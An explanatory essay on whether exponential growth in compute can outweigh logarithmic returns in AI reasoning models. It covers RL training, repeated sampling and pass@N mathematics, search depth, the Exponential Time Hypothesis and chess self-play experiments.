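# Can growth in computing power outweigh the algorithmic limits of AI reasoning models?

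## What is in dispute

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long chain of thought, with trial calculations, checks and changes of direction, before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, and other developers followed within months. Such models improve when developers train them longer, and when users let them reason longer or make several attempts at the same problem. All of this takes compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. On many tests, each further gain of the same size takes several times more compute than the one before. Some writers conclude that progress must slow, since no company can multiply its spending forever. Others reply that computing power has been multiplying for decades and still is, and that people who relied on that growth have forecast well.

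Researchers measure compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The largest training runs of early 2025 used more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. Because these quantities grow fast, people usually compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

### How developers make and use a reasoning model

In pre-training, the first stage, a neural network learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, in a vast body of text. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but reasons unreliably, and extra time helps it little. In an early 2025 primer, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, noted that models like the original GPT-4 improved only slightly when users simply told them to think longer.

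RL training, short for reinforcement learning, changes that. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes 16 attempts at each question. A simple program compares each final answer with the known one (or, for code, runs tests) and hands out a reward. Each attempt then gets a score relative to its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

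Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$. Training makes the tokens in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every reward is the same and the model learns nothing from that question. The model can therefore learn only from problems it already solves sometimes with this kind of training.

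DeepSeek did not show the model how to reason, but the model's chains of thought still grew longer during training, and its one-try accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The approach works best where results can be checked quickly. Software can verify a formal proof automatically, but Epoch AI pointed out that it may take several minutes to find out whether a robot arm has put a dish in the dishwasher.

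Developers pay for pre-training and RL training once per model, but inference compute, which is used to run the finished model, adds a cost for every question. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, shows accuracy on the AIME rising steadily with more RL training in one chart and with more thinking time in another. Both charts plot compute on a logarithmic axis, so the returns are logarithmic, meaning that every tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points.

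Much inference compute goes to search, in which the system generates and compares many candidate steps or answers. The crudest method is to run the model repeatedly and keep any answer that passes a check. The share of problems for which at least one of N attempts is correct is called pass@N, or coverage. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that repeated sampling is practical only where right answers are easy to tell from wrong ones. Without a checker, the system has to choose among its own answers by a vote or a learned scoring rule. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring model picked from 1,000, so gaining 19 points took a thousand times as many attempts.

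Search can also happen inside a single chain of thought. The model tries one approach, writes that something looks wrong, then goes back and tries another, without a separate program directing it from branch to branch. *o1: A Technical Primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes this as implicit search, which the model learns through RL training.

### The case that progress must slow

The philosopher Toby Ord makes this argument at length in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay published by the research organization Forethought. He starts from the logarithmic axes of the o1 chart, which mean that steady gains in accuracy require exponentially more compute. Computer scientists usually take that as a sign that a problem is intractable, or at least that the method is close to brute force. Compute for pre-training has grown in a similar way. GPT-3 used roughly 70 times as much as GPT-2,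 and GPT-4 roughly 70 times as much as GPT-3.

Increasing compute may improve performance even less when it is used for RL training than for inference. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares the slopes of two OpenAI charts for o1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the model's AIME score from about 20% to about 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL training compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL training compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, so Ord had to estimate the scale from the image, but he found a similar slope in a later chart for o3, o1's successor.

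RL training may only make a model more reliable at solving problems that its base model can already solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave base models and their RL-trained versions the same problems and many attempts at each. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then passed them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, they found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 out of 25. If this holds generally, the base model sets an asymptote, a level that performance approaches but does not pass however much RL compute developers add.

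Later experiments partly fit that picture. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong before RL training and right afterwards, and found that the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues let a base model write its own answers and swapped in the RL-trained model's preferred token only where the two models' top choices differed. They replaced about 4% of tokens, which recovered 90.5% of the accuracy gain on 120 AIME problems. These replacements redirected everything that followed them, and the answers came out nearly twice as long, so the result does not prove that RL training does very little.

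Whether RL training adds anything new seems to depend on which problems developers train on. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pre-trained small models from scratch on synthetic problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so they knew exactly what pre-training had covered. On problems of that size, RL training raised one-try accuracy but did not change pass@128. When they trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just past what the model had seen, pass@128 rose on harder problems too. Training on problems far out of reach did not help, as one would expect from the scoring formula. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@256 in several full-size model families after training aimed at problems on the edge of a model's ability, though a teacher's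 guidance supplied some of the new reasoning. So "RL only sharpens" seems a fair description of much of the RL training that researchers examined in 2025, but too strong as a general rule.

The line between sharpening an existing ability and creating a new one is also blurry. A model that gets each step right half the time completes a ten-step solution in about one of a thousand attempts, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in about six of ten. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that the first model does not already have the ability to solve the problem, and that RL training builds new abilities by making the component skills dependable.

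Budgets also limit how fast RL training can grow. It began so small that developers could multiply it at almost no extra cost. On Ord's illustrative figures, the tenfold increase in RL training from o1 to o3 raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute used for pre-training. Once RL training uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11, a factor of 5.5, and each one after that multiplies the total by nearly ten. Epoch AI similarly concluded in 2025 that RL training could not keep growing tenfold every few months and would soon have to slow to the growth rate of training compute as a whole, then about fourfold a year. It added that developers might run short of suitable problems. Ord concluded in October 2025 that cheap gains from RL training were almost over, which would leave further progress dependent on inference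 compute, which developers must pay for each time a model is used.

### The reply

The other side's argument goes back to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform, by a large margin, methods that build in researchers' own understanding of a subject. He argued that this happens because the price of computation keeps falling exponentially, so much more of it becomes available soon after a research project ends. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human chess knowledge. Search and learning from self-play did the same in Go some twenty years later. In speech recognition and computer vision, built-in knowledge also helped at first, but progress then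 flattened, and the breakthrough came from scaling up. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and reasoning models use both.

The modern reply accepts Ord's premise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* in February 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it. Altman took this as good news because it means that more spending brings continuous and predictable gains. Arithmetic shows why both can be right. If each tenfold increase in compute adds $b$ points, and compute grows by a factor $g$ every year, performance rises by $b \log_{10} g$ points a year. With fourfold growth, that is about $0.6b$ points a year for as long as the growth lasts. If growth drops to twofold, the yearly gain halves but does not stop.

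Better techniques or data also reduce the compute needed for the same performance. This algorithmic progress is central to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a direct reply to Ord. In April 2025, one OpenAI model used 43 million tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. A newer one used about 5 million that December. After allowing for the newer model's higher price per token, the cost had fallen about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates the general trend at five- to tenfold a year. At tenfold a year, a task that costs 50,000 dollars today would cost 500 in two years.

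Ord had anticipated part of this in *The Scaling Paradox*, which argued that such improvements reduce the compute needed by a constant factor but don't change the shape of the curve, so the next gain still takes a multiple of the compute used for the last. Epoch AI answered that the slope can change in RL training, and cited an experiment in which a newer method gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as the one DeepSeek used. The experiment shows that the slope can change, but it was far smaller than the training of o1 or o3, so it doesn't show how much the slope has changed for frontier models.

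Advocates of scaling also point to expected limits that did not appear. In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the writer Gwern Branwen admitted expecting models to fall below the scaling trend by about 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. GPT-3 had 175 billion and stayed on trend. In February 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that performance in RL training rises with the logarithm of the amount of training across a wide variety of tasks, as it did in pre-training. His account is first-hand, but he has a stake in the answer and outsiders cannot inspect his data.

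Sutton's essay only partly supports the way it is used today. Sutton relied on computation getting cheaper, but the recent growth in training compute has also depended on companies spending far more. That spending can reach a limit even while prices are still falling.

### Three readings of "outweigh"

People who ask whether growth in computing power can outweigh these limits may be asking any of three questions, and some of the disagreement comes from confusing them.

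The most modest question is whether progress continues at all. Logarithmic returns imply that it does, as long as compute keeps growing and the curve has no asymptote within reach. Ord does not deny this; he expected that a further tenfold increase in RL training might still bring another jump in reasoning ability. The relevant evidence comes from mathematics and from controlled experiments, in which researchers hold the method fixed, add compute and check whether performance flattens. Pass@N at large N is useful because it can reveal a ceiling that single-attempt scores do not show. A flat line on one benchmark is weak evidence of a ceiling, since the model may already answer all the questions correctly.

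A more demanding question is whether progress will keep its present pace. Ord's summary is that progress looks impressive per year but unimpressive per unit of resources. Judging the pace requires dated measurements of chips, spending and electricity, estimates of how much past progress came from compute, and measures of capability over time. Laboratory curves cannot settle the matter, because the question is about years. One measure of capability over time is the time horizon used by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Scored forecasts also help, because they test predictions of a steady pace against specific dates. Cost matters too, because if a new record takes thirty times the inference compute of the old one, the pace has held only for users who can pay.

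The strongest reading is that more compute alone will take today's methods to human-level AI or beyond. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, flatly denies this, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that the field is returning to an age of research. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports both views, but also notes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. *The Bitter Lesson* supports this reading less than its reputation suggests, because chess and Go each required someone to find a method that could use the extra computation. Amodei's version of the hypothesis lists seven things that matter, including the quantity and breadth of the data and a training goal that can keep scaling. According to the podcast's host, Sutton is himself skeptical of language models.

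To test whether growth in computing power can outweigh algorithmic limits, researchers have to separate the effects of computing power from those of better methods, for example by running an old program on new hardware and a new program on old hardware. They can do this almost perfectly with game-playing programs but only roughly with language models. Successful forecasts are the least useful evidence on this question, because forecasters extended trends that already reflected both bigger computers and better methods.

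## Why search has diminishing returns

Repeated sampling is the easiest kind of search to analyze. Suppose each attempt at a problem has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and all $N$ fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so

$$\text{Pass@}N = 1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-pN},$$

where the approximation holds for small $p$. On average the first success takes $1/p$ attempts.

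If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.001$, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, 2,300 give 90%, and 4,600 give 99%. If $p$ is 0.000001, a thousand attempts give only a 0.1% chance. Reaching the same chances as before takes a thousand times as many attempts, or 2.3 million for 90%.

On a single problem, though, returns don't diminish at first. While $N$ is far below $1/p$, Pass@N is roughly $pN$, so doubling the attempts roughly doubles the chance of success. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many attempts, and after that only 10 percentage points are left to gain. The long, slow curves on benchmarks must therefore come from the mix of easy and hard problems.

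### From one problem to a whole benchmark

Take an imaginary benchmark with five equal groups of problems, on which a model's chance per attempt is 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. Applying the formula to each group and averaging gives:

| Attempts per problem | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 100 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 93% |

In the middle of the table, each tenfold increase adds 20 points because it brings one more group within reach. These returns are logarithmic, so they form a straight line on a logarithmic axis, as in the o1 charts that Forethought reproduced. The line flattens at the end only because the benchmark has no sixth group to solve.

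Problems in real benchmarks don't fall into neat groups. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024), a study of repeated sampling, found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell roughly as a power law, $aN^{-b}$, where $N$ is the number of samples. Once a model solves most of the problems, this quantity is almost equal to the share it still fails. The power law is odd because the failure rate on each problem, $(1-p)^N$, falls exponentially, much faster than any power law.

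Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to the very hard problems. Let $f(p)$ describe how a benchmark's problems are distributed over success chances, and suppose that near zero it behaves like $Cp^{b-1}$. For large $N$ the average failure rate is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N f(p)\,dp \;\approx\; \int_0^\infty e^{-pN}\,C p^{b-1}\,dp \;=\; C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b},$$

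where $\Gamma(b)$ is just a constant once $b$ is fixed. The intuition is simple enough. After $N$ attempts, the problems that remain are mostly those with $p$ below about $1/N$, and the share of such problems shrinks only as $N^{-b}$. A small $b$ means that many problems crowd close to zero.

If success chances are uniform between 0 and 1, then $b=1$ and the unsolved share is exactly $1/(N+1)$, so tenfold more attempts leave about a tenth as many failures. With $b=0.3$, tenfold more attempts only halve the failures. A model that fails 20% of a benchmark would then fail about 10% after ten times as many attempts and 5% after a hundred times. Each tenfold increase adds fewer percentage points than the last, whereas logarithmic returns would add the same number each time.

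Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law at large $N$ requires this kind of tail. They tested this explanation on Brown's data, in which Pythia, a family of small open models, attempted 128 competition mathematics problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with more attempts, while the average across problems followed a power law. The models were so weak that in many cases their chance of solving even the easiest problems was at most 0.1 or 0.01.

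This makes it possible to predict the results of heavy sampling with less compute, by estimating the distribution of $p$ from a modest number of attempts and then calculating coverage for larger numbers. On synthetic data with a known answer, the error in the exponent was about a tenth of that from ordinary curve fitting. However, after 10,000 attempts, a problem with $p = 0.000001$ looks the same as one the model can never solve. The method fits a smooth curve through these values of $p$ that are too small to measure. If some of the problems there actually have $p = 0$, coverage levels off below 100% and the predicted power law is too optimistic.

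### Search over steps

Most reasoning takes several steps, and one bad step can spoil everything after it. If each step offers $b$ choices, there are $b^d$ paths of $d$ steps. ($b$ here is the number of branches, not the exponent above.) A system that can examine $C$ paths, and wants to cover every possibility, therefore reaches a depth of

$$d = \frac{\log C}{\log b}.$$

With 30 choices per step, a million paths cover four steps, and a fifth takes thirty times as many.

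A good rule for discarding weak branches can deepen a search more than a much bigger computer can. If the rule leaves three choices worth examining instead of 30, the same million paths cover twelve steps. Each tenfold increase in compute then adds about two steps instead of two thirds of one. Pruning therefore does more than provide the constant-factor saving in compute that Ord expected from better methods. Search depth still grows only logarithmically with compute, though, and if the rule discards the right branch, the search can't solve the problem.

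Checking steps one at a time can remove the exponential cost. Suppose a solution has ten steps and a model gets each one right a quarter of the time. A complete attempt succeeds with probability $0.25^{10}$, or about one in a million. If software could confirm each step before the model moved on, the model would need about four tries per step, or 40 steps in all, which is as much work as four full attempts. Few problems come with such a checker. In mathematics, software can confirm that a step is valid, but it usually can't determine whether the step leads toward a solution, so the model still has to search much of the tree.

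Some tasks have no single right answer, only better and worse ones. Suppose the quality of attempts at such a task follows a bell curve and the system can always recognize the best one. The best of 10 attempts is then on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, the best of 1,000 is 3.2 and the best of 10,000 is 3.9, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Returns would be better if a rare attempt were hundreds of times as good as a typical one. That may be true of some research ideas, but recognizing the rare good one is then a large part of the work.

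### A ladder of returns

Ramez Naam, a futurist and writer, ranked these patterns in a guest post on the blog Noahpinion. Power laws, where output grows as input raised to some exponent, are in the middle. The doubling figures below are his, and the last column follows from the same formulas.

| Kind of return | Input needed to double output | Effect of a millionfold increase in input |
|---|---|---|
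| Super-linear | Less than 2 times | Output grows more than a millionfold |
| Linear | 2 times | Output grows a millionfold |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | 4 times | Output grows 1,000-fold |
| Power law, exponent 0.2 | 32 times | Output grows about 16-fold |
| Power law, exponent 0.1 | 1,024 times | Output grows about 4-fold |
| Logarithmic | Depends on the starting level | Six equal additions |
| Sub-logarithmic | Depends on the starting level | Six additions, each smaller than the last |

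Independent jobs can have linear returns, since a thousand copies of a model can serve a thousand customers in the time one copy takes to serve one. Naam notes that pre-training reduces prediction error as a power law, that many curves for inference compute look roughly logarithmic over the measured range, and that some results for teams of agents flatten sooner. He is arguing against the idea that millions of AI researchers working in parallel would set off runaway progress. Some models of that process assume very high returns. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, which Naam cites, assumes that doubling the effective research labor makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which is super-linear.

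A system's place on the ladder depends partly on what one counts as output. Suppose a model has an independent probability $\varepsilon$ of making an error at each step, and that one error ruins the task. It completes $d$ steps with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^d$, so the length at which it succeeds half the time is about $0.69/\varepsilon$ steps. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.5% raises its score on a test of single steps by only half a percentage point, but doubles this length from 69 steps to 138. A model's score can therefore look flat while its time horizon grows quickly. Real agents notice and fix some of their mistakes, so the formula is only a rough guide.

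### What happens when compute keeps growing

Logarithmic returns still bring steady yearly gains if compute grows exponentially, and the o1 charts give a rough idea of their size. On Ord's reading, a hundredfold increase in inference compute adds 60 points, or 30 points per tenfold. If compute grows fourfold a year, Epoch AI's 2025 figure for training, or only 2.5-fold, the gains are:

$$30 \times \log_{10} 4 \approx 18 \text{ points a year}, \qquad 30 \times \log_{10} 2.5 \approx 12 \text{ points a year}.$$

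A model would go from 20% to 80% in a little over three years at the faster rate and in five years at the slower rate. Ord found a shallower slope for RL training, 33 points per hundredfold increase in compute. At that slope, fourfold annual growth in compute would add 10 points a year.

Power-law returns are better still, because an exponential raised to a fixed power is another exponential. With an exponent of 0.2, which looks very poor on Naam's ladder, quadrupling compute every year raises output by about 32% a year and doubles it every two and a half years.

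The optimists' arithmetic is right, but it assumes that total compute keeps multiplying and that compute per question grows just as fast, and neither is guaranteed. If companies instead added the same amount of compute every year, the first doubling might take one year, the second two and the third four, though each would still add 9 points. If total compute quadruples while users ask twice as many questions, each question gets only twice as much compute, and the gain is 9 points instead of 18.

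The curve may also flatten. On the five-group benchmark above, compute beyond 100,000 attempts can add at most seven points. If a model had no chance of solving 30% of the problems, Pass@N could not exceed 70%, and faster growth in computing power would only bring it to that limit sooner.

 

It is easy to overlook the need to pick out the right answer, because Pass@N assumes a perfect checker. Suppose instead that a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. The first answer it accepts is right with probability

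$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

$N$ does not appear in this formula, so more attempts don't raise the share of accepted answers that are right. With $p=0.001$ and a checker that passes 1% of wrong answers, that share is only 9%. A checker that passes one wrong answer in 10,000 raises it to 91%. But for a problem with $p=0.000001$, only 1% of the answers that even this stricter checker accepts are right. To search for rarer successes, developers need a proportionally stricter checker. Voting can fail even when right answers are much more common. If 30% of attempts give the right answer and 40% agree on the same wrong one, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

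### Training changes the odds

The calculations so far treat $p$ as fixed, but training is meant to raise it. In the ten-step example, raising the reliability of each step from 25% to 50% increases the success rate from about one in a million to about one in a thousand. Doubling the reliability of each step therefore helps about as much as making a thousand times as many attempts, which would take five years of compute growth at fourfold a year.

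Training can also be much cheaper than search, because developers pay for it only once. Suppose training raises $p$ from 0.001 to 0.1 on some class of problems. The expected number of attempts per question falls from 1,000 to 10, a saving of 990. Even if the training cost as much as a billion attempts, it would pay for itself after about a million questions.

Training is hard to start when the model rarely succeeds. With 16 attempts per question, as in DeepSeek's method, a problem with $p=0.001$ produces at least one success in only 1.6% of groups. At $p=0.000001$, that happens in one group out of 62,500, and the model learns nothing from the others. Training can start with shorter problems instead. If the model gets each step right 25% of the time, it has a 6% chance of solving a two-step problem, and 64% of groups contain at least one right answer. If practice on two-step problems makes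 the individual steps more reliable, the chance of solving ten-step problems also rises, even if the model has never solved one. This fits the experiments in which training helped most on problems at the edge of a model's ability. It works only if the longer problems require just the same skills, which may not be true of a problem that needs a new idea.

Training also has diminishing returns. Raising reliability from 95% to 99% per step makes success on the ten-step problem only 1.5 times as likely, because the model already succeeds most of the time. The same improvement helps more on longer problems, raising the chance of success over 100 steps from 0.6% to 37%.

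### What worst-case complexity does and does not imply

Ord drew on a much older theory from computer science about how hard search is when he treated exponential growth in the resources required as a sign of intractability. The theory's standard example is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem has $n$ switches and a set of rules, each involving at most three switches. One rule might be met whenever switch 4 is on, switch 7 is off or switch 9 is on. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets every rule. Checking one setting is easy, but there are $2^n$ of them, or about $10^{30}$ for 100 switches. A computer can quickly translate any problem whose solutions are quick to check into 3-SAT, so a fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for all of those problems.

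In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for some constant $\varepsilon>0$, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem with $n$ switches in $2^{\varepsilon n}$ steps, up to a constant factor. If the hypothesis is true, doubling compute would add at most about $1/\varepsilon$ switches to the largest problem an algorithm is sure to solve. This limit has the same form as the tree formula, but it would apply to every possible method.

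The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm, found by AI, that disproves it. For any fixed maximum number of switches per rule, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, put it, the algorithms count all the valid settings in

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so no fixed $\varepsilon$ can work. The proof assistant Lean verified OpenAI's proof with a slightly weaker bound that is still enough for the refutation, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. P versus NP, the question of whether such problems have polynomial-time solutions, remains open.

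*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of OpenAI's method with a small example. The example has three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. Because the rules share switch 2, this total can't be found by counting the settings for each rule separately and multiplying. The algorithm instead introduces a parameter, $T$, and gradually replaces switch 2 in the second rule with switch 3 as $T$ goes from 0 to 1. The total is then $5-2T$. At $T=1$ the rules no longer share a switch, so the total is the product of two easy counts, $3\times 1=3$. The line has a slope of −2 there, and following it back to $T=0$ gives the original total, 5. Larger problems produce more complicated curves, and most of the proof is about keeping the time needed to reconstruct them below $2^n$.

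Nobody will solve a real problem faster this way. OpenAI's paper gives no value for the constant hidden in the $O$. Dias and Lima calculate that if it were 3, the general bound would improve on trying every setting only above about $10^{126}$ switches, while the observable universe has roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's version. Even in the easiest case he considered, it is faster than the best earlier algorithms only above about $2^{420}$ rules, down from $2^{33858}$. He also proved that no algorithm in a broad class built the same way can gain on general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ switches, so better constants alone won't make it practical. Impagliazzo told AFP that almost nobody would see immediate consequences (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). Ryan Williams of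 MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, called it "still a theoretical result", though one that opens the possibility of much more efficient computing.

Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, showed that the new algorithms extend to any guess-and-check computation, with a saving measured against the number of steps it takes. That saving can disappear when a problem is translated into 3-SAT. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of problems whose solution must form one connected network. A natural translation of such a problem needs about $n\log n$ switches for a network of $n$ points, and the extra factor of $\log n$ more than cancels the gain.

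Most of the older conclusions about hardness also survive in a slightly weaker form. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. It rules out running times of $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for every $\varepsilon>0$, where $L$ is the length of the formula, and the new algorithms are not that fast. If the hypothesis is true, the size of the hardest problems within reach still grows barely faster than the logarithm of compute.

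Structure makes a much bigger difference. In planar 3-SAT, the links between switches and rules can lie on a flat sheet without crossing, and the same hypothesis rules out only running times well below $2^{\sqrt n}$. Ignoring constants, $10^{18}$ steps are enough for 60 switches if the running time is $2^n$, and for 3,600 if it is $2^{\sqrt n}$.

We can therefore infer little from worst-case results about the slope of a reasoning model's curve. These results concern the hardest inputs of each size, as the size goes to infinity, for an algorithm that must never fail, whereas the o1 charts show average accuracy on a fixed exam, at ordinary sizes, for a system that may fail. Engineers routinely solve large 3-SAT problems from real applications because those problems have structure that their programs can exploit. Worst-case limits also apply to every solver, including human mathematicians, so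 they can't show that AI will stall below human ability. They do matter for problems with no structure to exploit, where a model can learn nothing that would raise $p$ and growth in compute adds only a few switches a year.

Mathematical research seems to be on the more favorable side of that line. OpenAI's refutation is a proof of about sixty pages, and no computer could have found it by trying every possible text of that length. The model must have given useful arguments a far higher probability than blind search would, and only experiments can measure how much higher.

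## What game-playing programs showed about search and hardware

Games give the cleanest measurements of what search and hardware can buy. An experimenter can let two copies of a program play thousands of games, give one copy more compute and change nothing else. The results go onto the Elo scale, the rating system that chess tournaments use. If one player's rating is $D$ points higher than another's, its expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

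$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points means taking 64% of the available points. A lead of 200 means 76%, and 400 means 91%.

### Chess programs against themselves

In 1982 Ken Thompson of Bell Labs made Belle, then the computer chess champion, play against copies of itself that looked one ply (one move by one side) further ahead. At depths from three to eight plies, each extra ply added 246 rating points on average. In a second experiment, Thompson and Joe Condon went to nine plies and found a gain of 217 points per ply. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, lists five more experiments from the years up to 1997. In those that varied depth, each extra ply added between 195 and 232 points.

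Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, cites an estimate that a chess program has to run about six times as fast to search one ply deeper. At that rate, Belle gained roughly 84 to 95 points per doubling of speed. Researchers who varied thinking time or speed directly found somewhat larger gains. TechMate gained 156 points per doubling of thinking time, and Zugzwang gained 109 points per doubling of speed over nine successive doublings.

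In chess, each extra ply of search seemed to add about the same number of rating points, which was better than most people expected. Search depth grows only with the logarithm of compute, so a constant gain per ply means a constant gain per doubling of speed, however strong the program already is. In Othello and checkers, each extra ply helped less than the one before. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) argued in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* that the same was true of chess. They thought the effect was hidden because chess programs still made so many errors, and played such long games against themselves, that the deeper searcher kept getting chances to profit.

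Heinz found neither side convincing because their matches had too few games. In a 20-game match, a score of 75% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, so the true lead could be anything from 40 to 480 rating points. He estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games. He then had Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time, play 14,650 games against versions of itself that searched one ply less.

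| Depths in plies | Rating gain | Deeper version won | Drawn | Deeper version lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 159 | 56% | 31% | 13% |
| 7 against 6 | 169 | 55% | 36% | 10% |
| 8 against 7 | 137 | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| 9 against 8 | 118 | 44% | 45% | 11% |
| 10 against 9 | 112 | 41% | 48% | 10% |
| 11 against 10 | 101 | 38% | 51% | 10% |
| 12 against 11 | 84 | 36% | 52% | 12% |

The gain from an extra ply fell by half, so returns to compute were worse than logarithmic over this range. The deeper version did not lose more often, but it won less and drew more, as one would expect when both sides make fewer mistakes. In another experiment that Heinz describes, the program Crafty still switched to a new best move about 15% to 17% of the time with each additional ply from 9 plies to 14. If Fritz was similar, deeper search kept changing its choice of move, but the changes mattered less.

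The researchers Guid and Bratko ran three chess programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. They found that how quickly the gains shrink also depends on the position and on the quality of the program's evaluation function, which scores a position without searching further.

### Deep Blue

Hardware still took chess programs past the best human player, because it was improving exponentially while human play was not. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999), who designed the chips for Deep Blue, recalls wanting to find out what would happen if a machine like Belle became a thousand times faster. A thousandfold speedup is about ten doublings, which would add 500 to 1,000 rating points at 50 to 100 points each. Belle played at the level of a national master, roughly 600 points below the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

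Deep Thought, which in 1988 became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play, examined about 700,000 positions per second. Deep Blue averaged 126 million in its 1997 match against Kasparov (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001, *Deep Blue*). That is 180 times as many, enough for about three extra plies by the sixfold rule. Much of the increase came from using more chips, since Deep Thought usually had two and Deep Blue had 480. In theory, the 480 chips could have examined about a billion positions per second, roughly eight times what Deep Blue averaged.

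Deep Blue was already searching 50 to 100 million positions per second when it lost an earlier match to Kasparov, 4 to 2, in February 1996. The score was level after four games, but Kasparov then worked out its weaknesses and won the last two. "Computation speed alone apparently didn't suffice," Hsu wrote. For the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chips but spent most of its time on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000. Some of the new features addressed specific problems from the Kasparov games, and others came from test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Deep Blue won in May 1997 by 3.5 to 2.5. Sutton's account of this match as a triumph of massive search is correct but incomplete, because it leaves out a lot of hand-built chess knowledge.

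The search also relied on algorithms, most importantly alpha-beta pruning. Once a program finds one good reply to a bad move, it can reject the move without examining the other replies. If it examines the best moves first, it can search roughly twice as deep with the same number of positions. Hsu estimated that this reduces the work by a factor of up to 40 billion for a search of Deep Blue's size. Hardware that doubles in speed every two years would take 70 years to provide the same gain.

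Another method, quiescence search, follows captures past the normal depth limit until the position calms down. In an early measurement, it was worth about four extra plies of ordinary search. It multiplies the number of positions searched by only two to four, whereas four extra plies can multiply that number by a thousand.

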